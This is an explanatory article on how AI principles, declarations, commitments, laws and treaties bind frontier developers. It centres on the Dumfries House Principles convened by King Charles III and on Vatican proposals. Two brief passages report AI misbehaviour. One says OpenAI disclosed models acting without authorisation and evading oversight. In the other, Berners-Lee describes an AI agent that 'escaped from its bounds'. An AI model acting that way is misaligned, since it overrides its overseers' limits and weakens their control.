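# Fundamental principles for frontier AI: who proposes them, how they are drafted and how far they bind developers

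## What are AI principles, and what can make them binding?

On 17 September 2026, King Charles III asked a group of AI executives, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide their technology, according to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026). Eleven weeks later, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks between American and European leaders, published ten such principles.

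Lists like this have appeared regularly since 2017, from governments, companies, researchers and the Vatican. Most of them bind nobody, as their authors usually admit. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), for example, reported that the ten are meant to set out values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. How far such a text can bind a company depends on what kind of text it is, who can interpret it, and what happens to someone who ignores it.

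Many recent texts address frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and companies' work to build stronger ones. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, gives a fuller description. It covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as narrower systems with harmful abilities. If "today's" refers to November 2023, the definition now covers many ordinary models. If it refers to whenever the definition is applied, nobody can tell from the text alone whether a given model is covered. Diplomats can leave this ambiguity unresolved, but a court would have to resolve it before it could fine anyone.

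### From principle to treaty

A principle is a general statement of a value or limit that does not by itself specify who must do what by when. For example, one principle on the December list is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" (quoted in Associated Press, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). That phrase does not mention a company, a test or a date.

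In a declaration, governments (sometimes with companies) jointly state what they believe and intend. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, the signatories "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", which are typical verbs for a declaration.

A commitment is a public promise by a named company or state to do a stated thing, so there is somebody to hold to it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists several sets, including the White House commitments and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in May 2024. Among other things, the companies at Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a policy that a company writes, and can change, on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is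 an example.

Specialist bodies write technical standards, which auditors can use to check compliance. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists it and the AI principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies) among the few non-binding texts that seem to have prevailed over competing ones.

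A law, such as the EU's AI Act, is a rule that a legislature enacts and that courts and regulators apply. A treaty binds states to one another. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. According to *Regulating AI from Europe* (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025), negotiators finalised the AI Act and the convention almost simultaneously in the summer of 2024.

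These names are only a rough guide to strength, as the convention shows. The Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, to enter into force. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", according to a summary of his analysis by the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The convention is a treaty in form, but so far it serves mostly as a signal, and governments earn some reputation for having signed. Signing is still a little more than a gesture, because the general law of treaties requires signatories to avoid acts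 that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose.

### Three scales

It helps to judge texts by their features rather than their labels. The standard tool for this comes from international relations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Snidal and colleagues, 2000) rates any text by its degree of obligation, precision and delegation.

Obligation is the extent to which a text legally binds its parties. The strongest form is an unconditional legal duty. The weakest is a text whose parties expressly deny any intention to be legally bound, as the states that agreed to the Helsinki Final Act did in 1975. In between are treaties with escape clauses and treaties that only require a state to "endeavor" to do something. A state harmed by a breach of a treaty can bring a legal claim and seek reparation. If the text was non-binding, the state can still complain and apply political pressure,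 but it has no legal remedy.

Precision is the extent to which the text fixes what conduct it requires. Abbott and colleagues use traffic rules to explain it. A legislature that writes "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" has decided in advance what counts as wrong, whereas "do not drive recklessly" leaves the decision to a court after the event. Vagueness can work perfectly well where there are courts to do this. American antitrust law rests on a very general prohibition in the Sherman Act, and judges have been filling it in ever since. Without such courts, the actors whose conduct a vague norm should govern mostly end up interpreting it themselves. (Precision is also not the same as strictness. A driver who would normally do 50 may slow down more for a sign that reads "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.)

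Delegation is the extent to which the parties have authorized a third party, such as a court, arbitrator or agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

The three scales vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. Technical standards score high on precision and low on the other two scales. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave content and compliance out of their definition. A non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty, and if the definition of law included obedience, researchers could no longer ask whether law produces it.

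Three invented sentences show how this works for AI.

"AI should be safe" scores close to zero throughout. It doesn't specify who must follow it, what counts as safe and for whom, or who judges compliance, so in practice each developer judges its own. Huang's own rule at the September meeting was of this type. He thinks a company should hold back a product that is not safe enough and keep engineering, which may be good practice, but the company alone decides what is safe enough.

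"We will publish test results before release" is much more precise. It specifies who will act, what they will do and by when, so outsiders can check whether the results appeared in time. It leaves open which tests it covers, how much detail will be published, and whether use inside the company counts as release. Obligation is low, though perhaps not zero. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the American ban on unfair or deceptive business practices as a general enforcement tool that extends to claims about AI, so a false promise to customers could in some circumstances become a legal matter. There is no delegation, because the promise gives no third party a role.

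The sentence "A regulator may fine a developer that does not" adds the other two scales. If it is in a statute, the duty is legal and an outside body applies it. But its precision comes entirely from the sentence before it. If the same fine were attached to "AI should be safe", the regulator would have a great deal of power, but the developer would have very little idea what to do.

The third sentence would also bind nobody if a company put it in a blog post, because a text gets its force from the procedure used to adopt it, however stern its wording. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which covers 101 laws, codes and guidance documents, counts 94 requirements phrased with "must", most of them outside hard law. Even a legislature can cite principles without making them law. The "whereas" clauses of a California resolution, available on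 the bill-tracking site LegiScan, quote all 23 of the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers and others drew up in 2017. These clauses give the reasons for the resolution and impose no duty on developers.

On these scales, the Council of Europe's convention would, once in force, be high on obligation and fairly low on the rest. Its principles, such as human dignity, transparency, accountability and reliability, are broad. A conference of government representatives will monitor how states carry them out, but, as Portfolio notes, it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. States may apply the provisions directly to private companies or take "other measures", and they need not apply them to national security. The convention also mostly excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation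 at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. For frontier developers, these exemptions seem a more important limit than the missing ratifications. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private actors through the AI Act, which is already binding law.

### What soft law is for

Soft law usually means norms that are meant to guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce directly. Abbott and colleagues use the term more broadly, for anything that falls well short on one or more of the scales, so they also count a vague treaty as soft law. The narrower sense is more useful for AI, where few of the texts are binding.

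One reason to choose soft law is speed. The Council of Europe began work on its convention in 2019 and opened it for signature five years later, and in the autumn of 2026 it still needed four more ratifications. The group that King Charles convened took eleven weeks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the convention, which had to accommodate 46 member states, several other governments and 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry. But *Aiming for AI Interoperability* finds that, in general, soft law on AI has developed far faster than hard law and in greater quantity. This quantity has become a problem too, because the texts overlap and compete.

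Soft law also allows agreement among parties who would not, or could not, sign a treaty together. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but China has not signed the European convention. Companies cannot normally become parties to a treaty, but they can sign a list of principles alongside a government or a charity. Soft law can also appeal to states because penalties between them, such as trade sanctions, tend to hurt both sides. Heavier penalties deter more breaches but do more harm when a breach happens anyway, so parties who expect some breaches may prefer a softer text.

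Non-binding principles are also easier to revise than laws. Governments are usually unsure which AI rules they will want in two years, so they have good reason to avoid a rule that takes five years to amend. Such principles can meanwhile help prepare for a later law. *Artificial Intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council Workforce* (2025) makes this case for the Gulf states, describing ethics codes and charters as "proto-statutes" that get companies used to coming duties and train the lawyers, auditors and engineers whom a later law will need.

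The known weakness of voluntary principles is that no outsider can enforce them, and the ease of revising them makes this worse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that frontier companies design their own voluntary commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria for judging themselves. It adds that they can revise the commitments unilaterally, and that when one company lowers its standards, competition pushes the others to follow. Principles can also be too vague to follow. Many of the Gulf codes, for example, demand "algorithmic transparency" without any audit procedure, so a company's compliance staff don't know how to meet the demand. Critics use the term "ethics washing" for the worst case, in which an organisation publishes ethical statements to gain trust or avoid regulation but doesn't change its conduct.

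In many places, though, there would currently be no AI-specific rules without soft law. Half of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* have no binding AI instrument of their own. France and Germany are in that half only because they rely on EU law. In Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa, the strongest text that covers general-purpose AI is guidance, a code of practice or a bill that has not passed.

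### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

Of the fifteen main texts below, only the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention are hard law in form.

| Date | Text | Issued by | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Participants in a conference of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit | Principles |
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | OECD | Principles |
| February 2020 | Rome Call for AI Ethics | The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life and co-signers | Principles |
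| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency | Principles |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | US AI companies | Commitments |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct | G7 | Principles |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration |
| May 2024 | Seoul Commitments | 16 companies | Commitments |
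| June 2024 | AI Act | European Union | Law |
| September 2024 | Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | Treaty, not yet in force |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN member states | Declaration |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Participating governments | Declaration |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Participating governments | Declaration |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Six states and a group of companies | Declaration |
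| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation | Principles |

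## What are the Dumfries House Principles, and how were they written?

The Dumfries House Principles, the newest list in the timeline, are named after the 18th-century mansion in Ayrshire, Scotland, where the talks behind them began. The Ditchley Foundation published them on 4 December 2026, and the next morning's front pages called them the King's "Machina Carta", according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). The comparison with Magna Carta only partly fits. English barons forced that charter on their king in 1215, and one clause let 25 of them seize his castles if he broke it. This time a king asked some of the world's most powerful companies to accept limits, and no one has a similar power to seize their property if they ignore them.

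### The ten principles

The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) summarises the list, and journalists have quoted parts of it. The ten statements below come from these sources, though two or more may belong to a single principle. Few of the quoted sentences specify who must act, so the second column is mostly inference.

| Statement | Who would have to act |
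|---|---|
| AI must serve human beings and the environment | Unnamed; in practice developers and their customers |
| AI is an essential engine of human progress | Nobody, since this is a premise |
| Prudence at the frontier is common sense | Frontier developers |
| AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design | Developers |
| Technical power confers no right to govern | Developers, and anyone else who controls powerful AI |
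| People must decide where the stakes are ultimate | Armies, courts, prisons, hospitals, insurers |
| Developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms | Developers and deployers, by name |
| Red lines need international agreement | Governments |
| The benefits and burdens of AI should be shared fairly | Unnamed; probably governments and companies |
| AI should expand opportunities for fulfilling work and education | Employers, schools and governments |

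The list takes continued AI development for granted and deals with how to go about it. Somebody who thinks that companies should stop building stronger models could hardly accept its premise that AI is an "essential engine" of progress. The mention of the environment looks like the host's contribution. Charles has campaigned on the environment for decades, and the Associated Press connects his interest in AI to his idea of "harmony", a balance between modern society and the natural world. However, the published quotations include no limit on energy or water use.

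A company could accept several of these statements without changing anything it does. Nobody has explained whether the "burdens" are lost jobs, electricity bills or something else, or who is to share them out. "By design" at least implies that safety belongs in the first plans for a model and not just in repairs after release. Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* adds that the drafters want rigorous testing before deployment and investment in ways to detect, measure and reduce risks. Testing before deployment is a sensible demand, but it leaves a large gap because a model that a company uses only internally might never count as deployed.

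Few people oppose prudence, so the principle about the frontier is easy to agree on but hard to apply. When the group first met, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just argued that the industry might need to slow down together, while Huang wanted each company to decide for itself when a product was safe. Both men could endorse the sentence "prudence at the frontier is common sense", which appears in Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), and still disagree about whether companies should make that decision together.

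Two related demands are more substantive. Developers must address the unintended consequences of AI, including "potential existential risks", or threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The word "potential" leaves open how likely these threats are. Ditchley also wants investment in safety to rise along with technological progress, especially as systems become more able to learn and develop independently, Eastern Eye reports. Outsiders could in principle check this from a company's accounts, but the test is weak because it sets no ratio between spending on safety and spending on capability. A company that spends twenty times as much on making models stronger as on making them safe could double both budgets and pass, even though the gap between them would also double. At the launch, Hassabis asked more specifically for "an order of magnitude more" resources and talent for safety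 and security research.

"Technical power confers no right to govern" is the most political line on the list. Its plain meaning is that the ability to build or run a very powerful system gives a company no authority over other people. Most democrats would think this obvious, but large technology companies rarely help write it down. How much the principle demands depends on what counts as governing. A company that decides who may use a model with dangerous abilities, and which questions it will answer for whom, makes choices that a state would normally have to justify to voters or courts. The principle is a serious criticism of how the industry works now if those choices count as governing, but it changes nothing if only a coup does. The quoted sentence also doesn't specify who should hold the power instead.

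The principle on human decisions comes closest to a rule. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), it requires that decisions to kill someone, convict them, or deny them care or liberty remain human, and that they be real decisions rather than ceremonial sign-offs. An officer who approves a hundred machine-selected targets in an hour has made a hundred human decisions on paper. To judge whether they were real, one would want to know how much time the officer had, whether he could see the evidence, how often he refused, and what happened to him if he did. An army or a hospital could record most of this, but the reported wording doesn't require it.

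In this version the list covers only decisions that go against a person. A hospital could therefore let software approve treatment automatically, which seems fine unless beds are short and admitting one patient means turning another away. The Associated Press gives a broader paraphrase, in which humans must always be in control of the technology because the "stakes are ultimate". That would also cover loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The two versions make different people responsible. Keeping a system correctable is mainly its developer's job, whereas armies, courts and hospitals make the decisions about killing, conviction and care, and AI companies can do little more than set terms for their customers.

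Under the principles, "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A developer trains the model and a deployer puts it to use. Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot on a frontier model and the chatbot recommends a fatal dose. The developer and the hospital would both bear some responsibility, but the quoted sentence does not specify whether their shares depend on control over the system, knowledge, profit or something else. If the sentence were in a statute, judges could decide how to divide responsibility case by case, as American judges have done with the Sherman Act's general terms. Without a statute, each side will probably propose the division that suits it.

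"Foreseeable" is a familiar term in negligence law, where a defendant is usually liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have expected. The word could give frontier developers an easy excuse, since their systems often surprise them. But the same list names biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems as dangers, so a company that helped to write it would struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen those harms. This may be the most likely way for the text to gain some legal significance, though no court has yet had reason to consider it.

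Those three dangers come from the principle on red lines, which are capabilities or uses that should be forbidden outright. Freedom Bunker reports that red lines should require international agreement, and that people who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held accountable. International agreement makes sense because a company that gives up a capability alone may lose ground to a rival in another country, and a self-replicating system would not stop at a border. But as reported, the principle leaves the task to governments. The companies did not promise to observe the red lines until a treaty is in place, although each of them could do so now. The words "without safeguards" also seem inconsistent with an outright ban, since they suggest that a developer may build the dangerous capability as long as it adds safeguards.

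Ditchley leaves aside philosophical questions, such as AI's ultimate form and what it would mean for people to stop being the only source of advanced intelligence. It also says it is not prescribing a regulatory system, but the drafters evidently expect somebody to regulate, because shared liability and internationally agreed red lines cannot exist without laws and treaties. The National paraphrases the disclaimer as saying that the guidelines "aren't designed to shape" future regulation. That goes further than Ditchley did, and governments are free to borrow the wording.

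### The King's invitation

The plan became public on 8 September 2026, when *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the King was convening about 30 AI leaders in Scotland.

Charles III cannot turn any of their conclusions into law. The British monarch is head of state, but ministers govern and Parliament legislates. A bill still needs royal assent, though no monarch has refused it since 1708. The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot summed up the monarch's remaining influence over ministers as the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. None of this gives the king authority over a chipmaker, but he can invite its chief executive to his house, and the invitation may well be accepted.

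They came partly for the glamour. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that there is "a certain sort of cachet" to Buckingham Palace. He also pointed out that Britain has a voice in AI, though the United States and China lead the field. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, thinks the gathering would have been impossible without the King. Arroyo ran the talks and could be expected to thank the host, but he is probably right that no charity could have assembled this group by itself. The King's invitation also could not be the first step towards a bill, as one from a minister might have seemed.

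Charles had been interested in the subject for some time. Fox News' *Britain's King Charles III demands 'urgency' and 'unity' to address AI risk* (2023) reported that he sent a video message to that year's summit at Bletchley Park, comparing AI to the discovery of fire and the splitting of the atom and asking for "urgency, unity and collective strength". Two years later, at an awards ceremony, he handed Huang a copy of a speech he had given on the dangers of technology, according to Il Foglio's *AI goes to court* (2026).

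By convention the monarch stays out of political disputes, including the one over how far to regulate AI. Beforehand, a royal official said that the King would listen rather than give his views, Stan reported, and a royal source told the press that he wanted to bring people together and encourage discussion. Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the palace also indicated he would speak to the participants before the talks but not take part in them.

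Charles then gave a speech in which he called the development of AI, and its pace, intriguing but also "deeply concerning". He spoke of the "existential dangers" of such technologies in the wrong hands and asked, "Surely, then, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" These are views by any ordinary standard, so the palace's description holds only in the narrower sense that he gave an opinion about the problem, partly through questions, but none about the remedy. He named no company or country, as The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026) noted, and did not take a side on the slowdown that was dividing his guests. At the launch in December he went a little further and called for "more rapid and practical implementation" of the principles. By then he was backing a text that the guests had helped to write, which is less risky for a king than proposing a policy of his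 own.

### Who came

The September meeting was held on the 17th at the headquarters of the King's Foundation, Charles's charity. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, including some in which models acted without authorisation or evaded oversight.

It is unclear how many people attended. Politico's figure of about 30 described the plan, and Eastern Eye later reported around 60. Both could be correct if Politico counted only the invited AI leaders and Eastern Eye counted everyone in the room. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), a statement for the King's Foundation, mentions people from civil society and government as well as technology, but Eastern Eye describes all 60 as figures from the technology industry. The palace released no full guest list, so outsiders cannot confirm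 how many people attended or who they were.

The names in the table come from several reports, including NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026) for September and LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* for December.

| | Dumfries House, 17 September | Buckingham Palace, 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chair | Demis Hassabis |
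| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | Representatives, without Huang |
| OpenAI | Sarah Friar, chief financial officer | George Osborne, head of OpenAI for Countries |
| Anthropic | Tino Cuéllar, head of global affairs | Liam Booth-Smith, regional policy leader |
| British government | Kanishka Narayan, AI minister | Andy Burnham, prime minister; Ollie Ilott, head of his AI taskforce |
| The Church | Paolo Benanti, a Vatican adviser on AI | Archbishop Miguel Maury Buendía, the Vatican's ambassador |
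| China | Represented, without details | No report of a representative |

Others at the palace included Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, Stephen Schwarzman of the investment firm Blackstone, and representatives of Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and Arm. None of the lists includes Meta, Elon Musk's xAI or a Chinese developer, but the lists are partial, so they may have attended.

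The guests were senior, but none of those named from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic was in charge of building models when they attended. Hassabis, probably the best-known scientist in the field, had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, according to The National. OpenAI sent its finance chief and then a former chancellor of the exchequer. Anthropic sent policy staff both times, not Amodei. Such people can agree to a statement of values on a company's behalf, but they are less well placed to promise that a training run will stop.

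The Chinese participant's presence in September could matter more than its brief mention suggests, because the red lines depend on international agreement. Buckingham Palace confirmed that the participant attended but would not elaborate. The significance depends largely on whether the person represented a company, a university or the government, and whether he or she stayed involved in the drafting.

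### Eleven weeks of private talks

After September the work passed to the Ditchley Foundation, which had already facilitated the first meeting. The philanthropist Sir David Wills set it up in 1958 as a privately funded charity to support the alliance between the United States and Europe. According to the foundation's *Our Governance*, he acted out of painful memories of the Second World War and fear of the Cold War. The foundation usually brings officials, executives and experts together for private talks at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire. It has worked on AI for about ten years. Before the 2023 Bletchley summit, it held a preparatory discussion with the University of California, Berkeley, that included Chinese participants and leading AI researchers.

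Ditchley holds its conferences under the Ditchley Rule, its version of the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. According to the Ditchley Foundation's programme for a conference on AI and national security, the rule also covered the online briefing afterwards, where an invited audience heard the main findings and asked questions. For the Dumfries House talks, the foundation uses only the word "confidential", so the exact terms may have been different or stricter.

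Executives of rival companies have obvious reasons to prefer confidentiality. A policy chief who concedes in private that a competitor's safety practice is better than her own company's does not want to read it in a newspaper. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from reconstructing how the text came about, which is somewhat inconsistent with the group's wish for AI to be transparent by design. Ditchley has published no drafts or minutes and has not disclosed who wrote the text. Charles mentioned "robust" discussions and disagreements, which he evidently knew about second-hand, but he did not say what they concerned. We don't know, for example, whether anyone proposed that the companies adopt the red lines themselves, or who objected if so.

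The talks ended on 4 December with the publication of the principles and a reception at Buckingham Palace. Charles told his guests that the question of responsible use had by then become "even more acute". That same week, people in the AI industry had warned that advances in the technology could undermine the encryption that protects online banking and government secrets.

### Did the companies sign?

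Freedom Bunker writes that no company has formally signed the Dumfries House Principles, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, found no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. Some of the coverage was less precise. LBC reported that leading firms had "agreed" the principles, and Thesis9 that they had "put their names to" them. LBC's claim is defensible if it means that the firms' representatives helped to settle the wording, but Thesis9's is misleading without a list of names.

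Royal sources told the Press Association, a British news agency, that the companies showed their voluntary support for the principles by helping to draft them and by attending the reception. Attendance is poor evidence of support, because an archbishop and an investor also came, and Huang attended in September while arguing against the slowdown that some of the others wanted. Help with drafting is better evidence, because people rarely spend weeks on a text that they reject. But the talks were confidential, so the public cannot see which company supported which sentence. A company that dislikes one of the ten principles can also truthfully say that it never signed them.

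Osborne said that OpenAI's staff "welcome" the principles and that companies like his must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress" and that people are always in control. Hassabis called the principles an "important initiative". Neither man promised that his company would follow them. Ditchley's announcement and LBC's report of the reception include no statements from anyone at Nvidia, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon.

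The principles therefore bind developers less than the Seoul Commitments do. Both are voluntary, but here no company has made a promise of its own. Critics could still quote the Dumfries House Principles back at the companies, as Thesis9 suggests. This would probably embarrass OpenAI more than Nvidia, because an OpenAI executive has publicly welcomed the text. His remark about safety setting the pace may be more useful to quote, because it came from the company itself and concerns something outsiders can partly observe.

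### First reactions

Hassabis gave the most developed defence. He told guests that the world needs "time and space to get the science right", and that the window for this is getting shorter. Khaleej Times reports that he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by, which he thinks are in some ways more important. He added at the palace that such questions "cannot be left to technologists alone", and he has also called for international standards on AI development, so it would be unfair to accuse him of changing the subject from enforceable rules. But a company that wanted to avoid rules could use the same words.

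Berners-Lee called the principles timely. He told LBC that he was excited about cures for diseases and worried by cases in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had "escaped from its bounds". He understands the principles to mean that people must always constrain AI so that it cannot escape. His reading is stricter than most of the published wording supports, and if other prominent guests adopt it, the companies may find they have endorsed more than they intended.

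Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and described the work they leave undone. He said engineers have to make clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. He added that they have to test, verify and monitor systems as these change, and be equipped to intervene when something goes wrong. The principles would need to cover this work to become more precise.

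Early critics objected mostly to the principles' lack of force, not to their content. Freedom Bunker's headline calls them "10 Rules That Bind No One", and its article points out that the companies need not report on what they do. The lack of reporting is the more interesting omission. Fines require a law, but the companies could simply agree to publish a yearly account of how each applies the ten principles, which would let outsiders compare them. Il Foglio was sceptical even before the first meeting, remarking that after the recent warnings the King's question about developing AI for the good of humanity seemed outdated, with humanity "already all but doomed".

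The organisers say they have only started. Charles said that the principles "are not, and could never be, the final word", and hoped that they would help people to "translate principle into practice". Arroyo called the launch "the beginning not the end of the AI story" and promised that Ditchley would keep supporting international efforts with a range of partners. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected a finished code after eleven weeks, but it would be stronger if the announcement had set a date for a review or named someone responsible for it. The next step with a date is the British government's attempt to get the G20 to adopt an AI agreement in Manchester in November 2027.

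## What have the Vatican and other monarchies proposed?

The Vatican, a state ruled by an elected but absolute monarch, began discussing the limits of AI with the people who build it before Charles did. It has held talks with Silicon Valley executives, known as the "Minerva Dialogues", for nearly a decade. Google and LinkedIn have taken part, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report from the American bishops' conference. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have also published AI principles. Their rulers, unlike Charles or the Pope, can turn a principle into law in markets where AI companies want to do business.

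### The Rome Call

The Rome Call for AI Ethics dates from February 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT was released. Its first signatories were the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (Rome Call, *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*).

The Rome Call for AI Ethics has six principles. AI systems must in principle be explainable (transparency), and their designers must consider the needs of all human beings (inclusion). Those who design and deploy the systems must act responsibly (responsibility) and avoid creating or following bias (impartiality). The systems must work reliably (reliability) and securely enough to respect users' privacy (security and privacy). The sponsors call this programme "algor-ethics", a word that Paolo Benanti, the Vatican adviser who later went to Dumfries House, helped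 to popularise.

Signatories "commit to follow what the Rome Call principles dictate", according to the Holy See Press Office (2024), but it is hard to tell whether a company has kept that promise. Nobody can yet fully explain why a large language model gives one answer and not another, so on a strict reading Microsoft and IBM break the first principle, on explainability, whenever they sell access to one. The qualifier "in principle" presumably allows this, though it is unclear whether it means that an explanation must be possible in theory or that explainability is a rule with exceptions. The RenAIssance Foundation, a Vatican non-profit, promotes the Rome Call but cannot inspect or fine companies.

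Fortune (2020) noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed. Cisco joined in April 2024. Of the three technology companies named here as signatories, only Microsoft is close to frontier AI, largely through its stake in OpenAI. Fortune also reported that Microsoft and IBM already belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group with its own ethical principles, which critics had accused of using its influence to water down regulation. That accusation concerns a different body and doesn't show that the companies signed in Rome for the same purpose. Some computer scientists worried instead that such principles could be too restrictive and block beneficial uses.

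The Pontifical Academy for Life is still satisfied with the Rome Call, although by May 2026 the Pope wanted more than signatures. That month the academy's president, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, told a conference that the text finds "very strong confirmation" in current debates about AI, according to the Rome Call's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026).

### The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*

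An encyclical is a long public letter in which a pope teaches on faith or morals, and it is one of his most authoritative documents. Leo XIV devoted his first, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

The date implies a comparison with *Rerum Novarum*, which defended fair wages and workers' associations against the abuses of early industry. It bound no employer, but it encouraged Catholic trade unions and parties that later helped to pass labour laws. Leo XIV probably hopes for a similar effect, though much of that legislation took decades.

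Leo bases his case on human dignity. In Catholic teaching, people's worth does not depend on what they can do, so a machine that outperformed them at every task would not lower their worth or acquire the same worth itself. The bishops' conference quotes a short version from the launch: "every person is unique and irreplaceable". In the encyclical, Leo applies this principle to war and considers it "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI systems, PBS reported.

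If the objection rests on dignity, better accuracy does not answer it, because a targeting system that made fewer mistakes than any officer would still be the wrong sort of thing to decide who dies. A critic could reply that bystanders have dignity too, and that requiring a human decision would be hard to justify to them if more of them died as a result. The reply has some force, but it depends on armies using a more accurate system to kill fewer bystanders rather than to strike more targets.

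Leo's second theme is power. He denounced a "culture of power" behind the AI race, and told the audience at the launch that AI must be "disarmed" and freed from logics that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". His explanation suggests that he objects mainly to what AI is for and who controls it, although "disarmed" sounds like a demand to stop development. This is close to the Dumfries House line that technical power gives nobody a right to govern. Leo also wants regulation to limit that power. He calls for "adequate regulatory tools" that can uphold justice and curb the "distorting effects of technological power", in a passage of the 245-paragraph letter reproduced in Religion Clause's *Pope Leo's First Encyclical Addresses Governments as Well as Individuals* (2026).

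This puts him at odds with the Trump administration, which PBS notes has worked aggressively to deregulate AI. The encyclical asks states to require good conduct from companies, a change from the 2020 Rome Call, which invited companies to promise it.

Leo asks developers to work for the common good and not for profit, according to AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*. That is a lot to ask of companies whose investors expect a return. It is also vague, since most AI executives believe their products serve the common good and the phrase doesn't help anyone prove them wrong. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch. His appearance shows that at least one frontier developer takes the Vatican seriously, but it did not place any duty on Anthropic.

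Leo seems to see the weakness himself. On 30 October 2026 he told AI researchers at the Vatican that the principles are already known but the institutions to put them into practice are missing. He called this the "most urgent" challenge, and asked for shared standards, independent oversight and ways for people to challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. Of obligation, precision and delegation, he was asking mainly for delegation, which the Dumfries House Principles, published five weeks later, did not provide.

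In the same speech he insisted that machines are tools and should never receive legal status. If an AI system could be a legal person, its developer might try to shift liability onto it, and a system with no property could not pay damages.

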